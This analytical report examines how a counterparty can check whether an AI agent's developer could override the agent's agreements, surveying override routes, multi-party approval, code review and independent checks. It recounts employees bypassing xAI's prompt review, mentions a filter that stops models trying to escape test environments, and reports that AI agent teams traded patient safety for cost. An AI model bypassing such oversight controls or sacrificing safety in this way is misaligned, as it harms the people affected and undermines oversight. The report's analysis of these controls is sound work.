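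What Anthropic and OpenAI publish doesn't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI use multi-party authorization. Someone who deals with an agent from one of those companies would have to ask that company which actions need approval, and from whom. A developer that has published nothing on the subject may still use multi-party authorization, but the workshop cannot rely on a control it doesn't know about.

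### Who checks from outside

Approval rules are easier to find than arrangements for an outsider to check them. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* has the most developed arrangements. Signatories must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time it goes on the market. The report describes the security measures, justifies any departure from those the Code lists, includes the system prompt, and describes the versions of the model in use. Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires.

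The AI Office would therefore learn of some overrides. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier case for its safety, the developer must redo the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. A cancelled order for brackets would not trigger an update, since it poses no risk on the scale the Code addresses. The workshop does not receive the report, and the Code provides for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the largest risks. Developers may remove sensitive details from that summary.

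For level 3, RAND recommends testing by a highly capable outside team with employee credentials, to find out what a dishonest insider could do. This would be a good test of whether one engineer could bypass the approval step. Thiergart and colleagues let a developer's own security chief certify its buildings, but list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

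The table compares the main requirements, but the numbers of approvers are only roughly comparable. At Anthropic, the requesting engineer is one of the two people involved. NIST asks for approval from two authorised individuals and does not specify whether the requester may be one of them.

| Document and status | Action that needs approval | Number of approvers | Who they may be | Outside check |
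|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 3: recommendation, 2024 | Updating sensitive code | At least two | Not specified | An outside team tests the defences |
| RAND, level 3: recommendation, 2024 | Copying the full weights | Several | Must include a key executive | An outside team tests the defences |
| Thiergart and colleagues: draft standard, 2026 | Operations the developer lists, especially on covered models and their keys | Two | At least one custodian for operations on weights | The developer certifies its own buildings |
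| NIST: voluntary for private companies, 2020 | Commands, system changes, and deletion of records or backups, as the organisation chooses | Two | Authorised individuals | A separate entry covers independent assessors |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI*: voluntary way to meet a legal duty, 2025 | Access to unreleased weights | No second approver required | The developer decides whom to authorise | The AI Office receives a report; outside security reviews where appropriate |
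| Anthropic: description of its own practice, 2025 | Access to weights | One, besides the person asking | A second employee | No outsider takes part in the published procedure |
| OpenAI, as summarised by Blockport: company framework, 2026 | "Sensitive actions" | More than one | Not specified | Third-party audits recommended |

### What the approvals are for

None of the standards cites keeping a promise to an outsider as a reason to require approval. RAND is concerned with theft, and NIST recommends dual authorization to reduce the risk from insiders. The EU's Code aims to prevent unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the integrity of models, including against sabotage. This is closer to the workshop's concern, because sabotage can change what an agent does. But an override ordered by management is not sabotage, which is committed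 by someone acting against the developer.

OpenAI comes closest to mentioning promises. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that the company consults internal and external experts partly to "build confidence that we are meeting our commitments". Those commitments are about safety, though, and OpenAI does not give any outsider the power to withhold approval.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives a developer a reason not to bind itself too tightly. Signatories must assess the risk of "loss of control", which the Code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer that locked itself out of its own agent would deliberately give up some of that ability. The workshop asks only that its order be honoured, so the developer could still repair the agent or shut it down.

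## Listing the ways to override an agent and which need approval

The developer in the workshop example has at least eight ways to avoid the bracket order. It could retrain the agent's model, replace the model, edit the agent's instructions, change a filter, withdraw a tool, send the agent's work to a different model, switch the agent off, or cancel the order after the agent has placed it. Only retraining necessarily changes the weights. Replacing the model requires a program to load a different set of weights, and the other six leave the agent's weight files alone.

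Two-party control over weight access therefore misses most of the ways to override an agent. Reviewing changes to live software can catch several of them. Google and Anthropic have each described a process for such reviews, and two incidents at xAI in 2025 show what can happen when an employee bypasses review.

### Changing the model

An engineer at Anthropic who retrained the agent's model by hand would need a colleague's approval to open the weights. She might not need approval if she sent her examples through an interface like the one RAND suggests, or if the training job ran under an automated account with standing access. Retraining is also a clumsy way to cancel one order, because she would have to collect examples of the agent turning down brackets, train on them, and check that the model had not begun to turn down other things.

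Replacing the model is easier because the new weights already exist. The engineer changes the setting for which version the servers load, and a program fetches the files. She doesn't have to open either set of weights herself, although RAND would want several people to approve any new copy.

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, described another check on replacement in July 2025. According to a company statement reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, xAI runs numerous evaluations on a new version of the underlying model before connecting it to Grok's account on the social network X. Such tests may reveal that the new model behaves badly. They give nobody a reason to ask what the old one had agreed to.

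A developer can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, notes that xAI's Grok 4 Fast uses one set of weights for two modes. A parameter sent with each request determines whether the model reasons before answering. Anyone who controls that parameter could make a purchasing agent more or less careful.

### Changing what surrounds the model

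Editing the system prompt takes much less work. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that, after one of the Grok incidents, two computer scientists pointed to the prompt as the way to change a bot's output extremely quickly, without regard for the effect on the rest of the system. One line telling the agent to withdraw from bracket orders might defeat the workshop's agreement.

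A prompt's effect depends partly on the model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt edit alone could explain Grok's worst behaviour, because a similar edit would not make other models produce racist output. But a well-behaved model has much less reason to refuse an instruction to cancel an order. Code review is the control to look for, if the developer treats its prompts like code.

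Filters can stop an agent from keeping its word. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse are language models separate from Claude. They read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. Vetted customers can get exemptions from some of this filtering, but Anthropic reserves the right to turn it back on if it identifies possible misuse. Anthropic can therefore change the filtering for one customer without affecting the others.

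In August 2026 Anthropic described a newer filter for its test environments. If a model tries to break out of the environment, the filter blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A similar filter on a purchasing agent could stop an order after the agent had decided on it but before it reached the workshop. Retraining a filter changes the filter's weights but not the agent's, and turning a filter on or off changes neither. The ASL-3 report explains how Anthropic vets customers for exemptions, but it doesn't name anyone who must approve a change to a filter. Anthropic also aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a new way around them, so it could hardly promise to leave them unchanged.

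Withdrawing a tool may not involve the AI staff. An agent that can't log in to the purchasing software can't confirm an order, and the person who administers that software may work in finance. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how such permissions work at a large company. Every program runs under its own identity, presents cryptographic credentials when it requests something from another program, and gets it only if that identity has permission. Removing one permission would cut the agent off from purchasing without changing anything else. NIST's dual authorization could cover this step, but only if the developer lists it among the actions that need two people.

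Routing sends a request to a different model that is already running. On October 7, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot, the AI agent app from his company SpaceX, would use whichever model was best for a task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He did not say which tasks would go to which outside model (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A counterparty that had learned to trust Grok could end up dealing with Claude. SpaceX reaches Claude through Anthropic's interface, so an approval rule for SpaceX's own weights could not cover the switch. Anthropic could also change Claude further. The router is ordinary software, which a developer can put under the same review as its other code and settings.

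xAI used the last two routes on a single day, July 8, 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments on X. The bot appeared to stop giving text answers that afternoon, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). For a while it produced only images, and then it stopped producing those too. xAI also said it was removing posts that Grok had already published, and that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. So within hours the company had apparently stopped the agent, added a filter and cancelled some of what the agent had done. None of these steps required access to Grok's weights.

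Downstream cancellation is the override that AI controls are least likely to catch, because the developer can do it without touching the agent. A purchasing manager could email the workshop to withdraw the order while the agent kept running as before. The company may have rules about who can cancel a purchase, but neither Anthropic's approval step nor any review of the agent's software would apply to the email.

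### From a proposed edit to a live agent

Suppose the engineer wants to add the line about bracket orders to the agent's instructions. At a company with strict control over production changes (changes to software in service), the line would go through these steps:

1. She proposes the change, and the system shows the old and new text for comparison.
2. Someone else reviews the change and approves or rejects it.
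3. The approved change enters the company's code repository as a signed commit, which is a saved change with a cryptographic signature from the key of the person who made it.
4. A build system, isolated from the employees who use it, turns the stored files into the package that will run. It also produces a signed record of what went into the package.
5. Before release, another program checks the record and refuses to start anything that did not come through the earlier steps.

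The build and release steps make the review hard to bypass. Without them, the engineer could get approval for a harmless edit and then deploy a different one.

Google enforces a sequence much like this one with a system called Binary Authorization for Borg, which Google (2019) presented as one of several technologies for reducing insider risk. When someone asks to start a program, Borg, the software that assigns programs to Google's machines, first checks whether the program meets the policy for that service. If it doesn't, Borg withholds the program's credentials and does not start it, even if the employee who asked has the authority to deploy software. Another check, run at least once a day, looks for running programs that no longer meet their policy and notifies the people responsible for them.

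The system's best protection against overrides is that it treats settings like code. Google's default policy requires review for any change to the options a program receives at launch. A system prompt or routing rule kept among those settings would need a second person's approval, although Google doesn't mention prompts. The policy for each service is also code, so an engineer can't loosen it alone.

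The system allows a looser policy, or none, for a service with no access to sensitive data. In rare cases a service can opt out of the check at launch if its owners give an adequate justification, and staff can skip the check in an emergency. Google also considers human review before release a poor fit for the iterative development of machine-learning code, and there it uses alternative controls that it doesn't describe. Retraining an agent might well fall under this exception, and if it did, readers couldn't tell from the public description whether a second person had to agree.

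Anthropic's published process has a narrower scope. In May 2025 the company said it had tightened the rules for repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, every commit must be signed, and designated teams own the critical parts. Anthropic did not say which changes need the additional reviews, or whether it keeps Claude's system prompts in these repositories. If the prompts are elsewhere, an edit to them might get a lighter review. Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have their own controls, including multi-party code review.

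Anthropic has automated some of its code review. Claude helps review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and recheck small updates to approved changes. By August 2026, Anthropic also used automated review to check changes to infrastructure code before merging them into the main copy. Automation saves time and avoids lapses caused by boredom. But if software alone approves an engineer's change, only one person has taken part.

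### Who counts as a second reviewer

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a widely used set of guidelines that helps companies protect their software from tampering at every stage between writing and delivery, and helps customers judge whether they have done so. Under SLSA's *Source*, a company can reach Source Level 4, the highest level for source code, only if two trusted people, one of whom can be the author of the change, agree to every change to a protected branch. A branch is a line of development, such as the one from which the company releases its product.

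Several details of the rule block obvious ways around it. Approval applies to the final version, so an engineer who edits her change after the review needs another review. Approval for an experimental branch does not cover the live one. The reviewer must also be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so Claude could not be the second reviewer. However, a company may grant a permanent exception to two-party review to a "trusted robot", such as a bot that moves code between repositories, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A language model might struggle to meet that condition if one engineer could edit its instructions.

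A company can also follow SLSA without a second reviewer. An early draft, SLSA's *Requirements*, called for two-person review only at its top level. A later version postponed addressing threats to source code, and SLSA 1.2 added the Source Track, which requires two-party review at Level 4. The separate Build Track covers how a company turns source code into finished software. Anthropic cited SLSA in May 2025 to describe signature checks in its build pipeline. Those checks do not imply that two people reviewed the source. A developer that advertises SLSA compliance should be able to name the track and the level.

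Like Anthropic's approval step, even SLSA's Source Level 4 would allow an override that management wanted. The organisation that owns the code decides what the software is for, and two-party review protects that purpose from individuals who would subvert it. SLSA cites SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the code redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught this. But SLSA states that it offers no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software.

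### What happened to Grok's prompt

Code review is a form of multi-party authorization, as Google points out in a book chapter. To work, it has to be mandatory, because an attacker can opt out of an optional review. The reviewer must also understand the change, or the review can become rubber-stamping.

In February 2025, several users of X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left open for users to read: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and had pushed it without confirming it with anyone at the company. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Babuschkin also said Musk was not involved and xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin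 thought the system was working as it should.

Because the prompt was public, people could detect the bad edit and complain, but publication did not ensure that anyone approved edits beforehand. One employee had changed what a live chatbot told its users without a colleague's approval. It is unclear from Babuschkin's explanation whether the employee ignored a required review or xAI didn't require one.

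By May xAI did have a review process for prompts, but it failed. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* carries the company's statement, which called the edit unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented the code review for prompt changes. xAI reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and made three promises:

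- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would have a team on duty day and night to respond when automated systems missed a problem with Grok's answers.

VentureBeat noted that xAI had not named anyone or given technical details about what had changed or how the change got through. Whoever made the edit might have broken the review system, used an official bypass, or persuaded a careless colleague to approve it. Each would need a different fix, so an outsider could not judge whether the promised checks were the right ones.

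Within two months of the promise to publish, xAI's published prompts appeared incomplete. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in early July xAI itself changed Grok's instructions to make it assume that media viewpoints were biased. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" soon afterwards, and Willison's best guess was that this edit was partly to blame. Willison also reproduces other lines that the Grok account on X later blamed, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". He found that this line was missing from the history of the prompts xAI had published. He described xAI's publishing process as manual and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

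xAI traced the July problem to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, independent of the language model, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to the statement on *Groks instructies*. Obsolete code in the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. An approval rule that covered only the prompt file could have missed such an update. To control what an agent receives, a company has to review the code that assembles the instructions as well as the instructions themselves.

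xAI went on publishing prompts after that. In mid-July it edited them again, partly to stop Grok from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and posted the edits on GitHub. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from November, credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. More recent evidence is thin. An undated page, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, lists the latest change to the published prompts as six months old. Either xAI had left its prompts alone for half a year or it had stopped publishing its edits, and the page can't settle which. As for the added checks, xAI's May statement did not describe them, so an outsider has no way to tell from it whether one employee could still change Grok's prompt alone.

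Other developers disclose less, or leave out parts that matter. The Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of frontier models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic publishes prompts and logs its changes to them, but these updates do not apply to Claude's API, which other companies build on. Willison reported that the published prompts also omitted the descriptions of the model's tools. A reader might therefore not notice if a tool disappeared.

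### Checking a developer route by route

For each route, the table lists the closest documented control, from any organisation, and a question to ask any developer. If a developer answers that nobody has to approve a route, that matters even if every other route is well guarded, because management needs only one route to override the agent.

| Route | System touched | Must someone open the agent's weights? | Closest documented control | What to ask the developer |
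|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Training system and weight files | Yes, though a program may do it | Anthropic's two-party control over weight access | Can one person start a training job that changes the live agent? |
| Replace the model | Servers and the setting that selects a version | A program loads the new weights; the engineer need not open them | RAND's recommended approval for each copy; xAI's tests before connection | Who approves a change of version? |
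| Edit the system prompt | Instructions and the code that assembles them | No | xAI's prompt review; Google's review of settings | Does the review cover all the text that reaches the model? |
| Change a filter | A separate model, or the switch that turns it on | No | Anthropic's vetting of customers for exemptions | Can one person turn on a filter for a single customer? |
| Withdraw a tool or credential | Accounts and permissions in other software | No | NIST's dual authorization, if the developer lists this action | Who administers the agent's accounts, and can they act alone? |
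| Route work to another model | Router and its settings | No | Google's review of code and settings | Which models may take over an agreement, including other companies' models? |
| Stop the service | Servers | No | Google's limit on which employees can modify a service | What happens to open agreements when the agent stops? |
| Cancel the act downstream | Purchasing system, email or published posts | No | NIST's dual authorization, if the developer lists this action | Who can cancel an agreement after the agent has made it? |

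## Choosing who must approve and how many

A colleague who is loyal to the company would refuse to help steal a model's weights because the theft would harm the company. But she has little reason to refuse an override that management has ordered, since the override does the company no harm.

Suppose each of two employees would independently join a theft with probability 1%. A theft that needs both of them then has a probability of 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But their decisions aren't independent if their common boss gives the order, because whatever leads one employee to obey will probably lead the other to obey too. If each obeys 95% of orders and they refuse the same ones, both will obey 95% of the time. Requiring approval from more employees under the same boss would change very little.

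### What an approver is worth to the workshop

An approval rule can fail the workshop in two ways. The approver may consent to the override, or the developer may find a way to override the agent without asking. The chance of an override, *q*, combines the two:

*q* = *t* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *a*]

- *t* is the chance that the developer wants to override the agreement.
- *a* is the chance that the approver consents when asked.
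- *b* is the share of attempts that can avoid approval, for instance because a manager can simply email the workshop to withdraw the order. (In the earlier calculation about theft, *b* had a different meaning.)

The workshop should accept the order only if *q* is below its break-even point of 0.4. In the table, *t* is always 0.5, and all the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | *a* | *b* | *q* | Workshop's decision |
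|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval rule | – | 1 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Colleague who judges for himself | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | Accept |
| Colleague under orders | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Outsider | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | Accept |
| Same outsider, but most attempts avoid approval | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | Refuse |

A fairly lenient colleague is a good enough approver for the workshop, as long as he is free to refuse. If he has been ordered to approve, requiring his approval adds no protection.

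The outsider in the last row is as strict as the one above, but the developer still narrowly loses the order because 80% of attempts avoid approval (*b* = 0.8). At that level, even an outsider who never consented would only lower *q* to 0.4, where the workshop gains nothing on average. Replacing the lenient colleague with the outsider lowers *q* only from 0.46 to 0.41. Keeping the outsider and cutting *b* to 0.5 lowers it to 0.275. A developer with many unguarded routes should therefore close some of them before looking for a stricter approver.

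Treating *b* as a fixed share probably overstates how well the rule works, because management needs only one route that doesn't require approval. If such a route is always available, *b* is 1 and the approver makes no difference.

### How many approvers

More approvers help if they decide separately, but each is another person who may be ill, travelling or slow to answer. Requiring approval from only some members of a group keeps the benefit of separate decisions without needing everyone to be available.

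Suppose each of seven outsiders would consent to an improper override 10% of the time, and would be available and consent to a proper change 90% of the time. Requiring all seven to approve stops almost every improper override, but also blocks a proper change more than half the time. Requiring any three lets through 2.6% of improper overrides and 99.98% of proper changes, which is better than a single approver on both measures. Requiring any five lets through only 0.02% of improper overrides and 97% of proper changes.

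These figures again assume independence. If there is also a 5% chance that something sways all seven approvers at once, such as a convincing false story from the developer, the three-person rule lets through 7.4% of improper overrides, and requiring more approvals cannot bring that below 5%. Past the first few approvers, a developer would gain more by making them independent of itself and of each other than by adding more.

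### Who could refuse the developer

Governments faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies how the English Crown became able to borrow heavily. The Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and had often failed to repay on the agreed terms, so people were wary of lending. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697. A war with France gave the government a strong reason to borrow, but it still had to find willing lenders.

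Lenders could rely on Parliament's consent because many members had wealth of the kind that earlier kings had seized, so they stood to lose if the Crown broke its word. The king also depended on Parliament for money and could not govern for long without it. Neither reason applies to the engineer's colleague. When a developer proposes an approver, the workshop can ask what the approver would lose if the developer broke its promise, and whether management can replace the approver or do without one.

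The table applies these questions to seven possible approvers. Except for the Trust, whose powers Anthropic has published, the entries are general inferences.

| Approver | Who controls the position | Reason to refuse an override | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Management | Conscience, or fear of later blame | Works for the people who want the override |
| Security team | Management | The override would weaken security | Cancelling an order for brackets would not |
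| Board of directors | Whoever elects the directors | The company's reputation | Shares the company's interest in cancelling, and meets too rarely for small cases |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust is separate from management | The company's public mission | Has no published power over individual overrides |
| Auditor | Usually the developer, which pays the fee | Professional reputation | May want the developer's business next year |
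| Customer or other counterparty | Itself | It bears the loss | May block sound changes that affect everyone |
| Regulator | Government | Legal duty, if the law covers the promise | Slow, and may want overrides of its own |

The Trust comes closest to Parliament's position. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The Trust alone holds a special class of stock, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain key decisions by the board. This notice does not let them veto those decisions. Because the trustees manage the Trust for a purpose rather than for particular beneficiaries, the workshop would also have trouble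 arguing that they owed it anything.

In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) normally approve a risk report and decide on any deployment that depends on it. The board and the Trust hear about the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

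This rule does require approval from people outside management, but it applies to catastrophic risk. The Trust's published powers do not let it approve or block a change to a deployed agent. The Trust could elect new directors, who could then replace the managers responsible, but the workshop would have scrapped its brackets long before then. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership, which is far removed from the workshop's purchasing.

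The same policy recommends that once AI can do the work of a developer's whole research staff, or dramatically speeds up AI progress, developers restrict the ability of everyone, including the chief executive, to get round the rules on internal use of their models. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. The restrictions are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse by insiders, but a developer that had built such controls could extend them to overrides. It would also find it hard to argue that nobody can restrict a chief executive.

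Auditors are easier to bring in, and Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers show how a developer might pick independent ones. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also looks for reviewers with reasons to be candid, and rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies. These reviewers publish comments, ideally within 30 days of receiving a report, but have no veto. An auditor who approved overrides would need a veto and would have to respond much faster.

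The workshop itself has the best reason to refuse. If cancelling its order required its consent, the developer could still get out of a bad deal by paying the workshop to agree. A payment of 10 would cover the workshop's loss of 6 and the gain of 4 it had expected. Both sides can therefore gain from cancelling if it saves the developer more than 10, but the order should stand if it saves less.

Customer consent is much less suitable for changes to the model, which may serve thousands of customers. A single customer who liked the model's old behaviour could block a repair that everyone else needed, or demand a large payment to allow it. A sensible arrangement would require the workshop's consent to cancel its order and a different approver's consent to change the model. The developer would also need a rule for model changes that happen to stop an order from being carried out, since otherwise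 it could cancel the order by retraining the model.

### Outsiders who hold the keys to the internet's directory

Since 2010, outsiders have shared control of a key that helps secure the internet's domain name system, the directory that turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine. Computers use digital signatures to check that entries in the directory are genuine, and those signatures ultimately depend on this one key, which is for the root zone at the top of the directory. An organisation called PTI operates the key under a contract from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, and publishes its rules under the name IANA.

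PTI's staff cannot use the signing key alone. The key is stored in a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outsiders who attend its use. PTI has two facilities, each with seven outside officers. Each officer holds the key to a safe deposit box in the facility that contains a smart card. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), at least three of the seven must supply their cards to activate the device, and at least three must be present while it is active. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy. The PIN doesn't have to be secret because security depends on who has the box keys.

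Consent in this system also expires. A signature may be valid for no more than 21 days and may not expire more than 180 days in the future, so PTI cannot collect ten years of signatures at one ceremony and then proceed without the officers. In a disaster, PTI may prepare signatures further ahead if its executives and the executives of a related key's operator agree. A developer could likewise make each approval of a change to an agent expire after a fixed period.

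The officers come from outside the organisations that run the root zone. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from an organisation affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that works with them on the root zone. Under the same criteria, officers are volunteers who serve without pay, though they can claim travel costs and a stipend. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current officers from 13 countries. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to scripts, audit logs and photographs of the ceremonies, so people who did not attend can study what happened.

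A weak point of these arrangements is that the operator chooses the officers. IANA reviews the applications, may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and may retire anyone who has served more than five years. It limits itself to one such retirement per scheduled ceremony. With a threshold of three, an operator using these retirements to install a friendly majority of the people in the room would need several ceremonies, and the changes would appear in the public list. The workshop should look for a similar limit on how quickly a developer can replace its approvers.

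The officers also have a narrower job than the workshop needs. They help activate the device, watch the proceedings and attest that everyone followed the procedure. IANA does not ask them to judge whether a signature would break someone's agreement. If a developer gave its outside approvers the same job, they would consent to nearly every properly documented override, and *a* would be close to 1 despite their independence.

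Refusing should be harder for these officers than for an outsider guarding the workshop's order, as long as the outsider doesn't also have to approve urgent repairs. If the officers withheld their cards for long enough, the signatures would expire and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine entries. An outsider who refuses to let the developer cancel the order only leaves it in place.

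IANA also expects each officer to attend only one or two scheduled ceremonies a year, and requires PTI to be able to arrange one at 30 days' notice. But a developer may edit its agent's instructions several times a week, and few outsiders would agree to review every edit. They could review only cancellations of agreements, which should be rare, if the developer keeps routine edits from having the same effect as a cancellation.

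### Whether a second check is a second judgement

Even an approver who is free to refuse may not look closely. Hospitals have the best evidence on this because many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses prepared and gave drugs while the researchers planted errors. The nurses worked both with one nurse checking alone and with two checking separately, in random order.

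A single check caught 66.3% of the errors and an independent double check caught 77.7%. If the second nurse had been as good as the first and their misses had been statistically independent, the pair would have caught 88.6% (1 − 0.337 × 0.337). In effect, the second check caught about a third of the errors a single check would have missed, instead of two-thirds.

The improvement came from nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did 26% better when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair, which suggests they relied on the second nurse to catch what they missed. Westbrook and colleagues call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

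Those nurses were following instructions to check separately, which nurses on real wards rarely do. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study of more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital whose rules required independent checks for most of them. Nurses made independent checks only 1% of the time. In 93% of checks they shared information, so the second nurse often knew what answer to expect. The researchers found no link between double-checking and fewer errors. Westbrook also cites an American intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, neither errors nor deaths increased. She is campaigning to end mandatory double-checking, partly because of the nursing time it takes.

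Earlier trials were somewhat more favourable, but weaker. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, including three randomised trials:

- A 46-week trial on three wards for elderly patients covered 129,234 doses. Nurses made 2.12 errors per thousand doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it. The researchers relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error, so they probably missed many.
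- In a trial of 5,238 insulin injections, the apparent benefit of double-checking was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual nurses.
- In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, a wrong dose got past 91% of the pairs assigned to single-checking and 67% of those assigned to double-checking. All the double-checking pairs caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others.

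Koyama and colleagues also note that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one, and that observers saw this happen in the simulation. An engineer who must approve her department head's request is in much the same position.

Talking a decision over doesn't guarantee that approvers will catch a mistake, either. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the step that was wrong and did not notice.

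The Institute for Safe Medication Practices drew a more hopeful conclusion in its reply to Koyama's review, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended independent checks for selected uses. Such checks may also help doctors. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* summarises a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency doctors regularly checked each other's work. Adverse events fell, though mainly because there were fewer near misses.

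The hospital evidence concerns mistakes, which both nurses want to catch. It is little help in estimating how often an approver would defy an order, but it suggests how a developer could make a free approver more useful. The approver should be experienced, not report to the person asking, and read the agreement and the proposed change before hearing management's reasons. She should handle few enough requests to give each one proper attention. A log with two names is weak evidence that any of this happened. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* warns that a hospital record of a completed double check does not necessarily mean the check was independent.

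### AI systems as approvers

An AI approver would not get bored and could read every proposed edit within seconds. But it could share the blind spots of the system it was checking, or treat the wider consequences as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of AI agents make the same choices as one agent working alone. The study used five Claude models, with each team running on a single model.

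In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and saving money. A team consisted of a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for part of the program.

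The teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two least capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer agent to approve each piece of work before the coder could finish it. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They repeated all three with reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

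The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any part of it. Teams organised this way did about as well on safety as a single agent. The lead helped because agents in ordinary teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Differences in those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over ordinary teams. In a second task, building a news recommender, they accounted for less of the advantage, but the same remedy was again the most reliable.

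Another experiment is more relevant to who should approve. Teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and the researchers added an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, these teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent, as judged by another Claude model.

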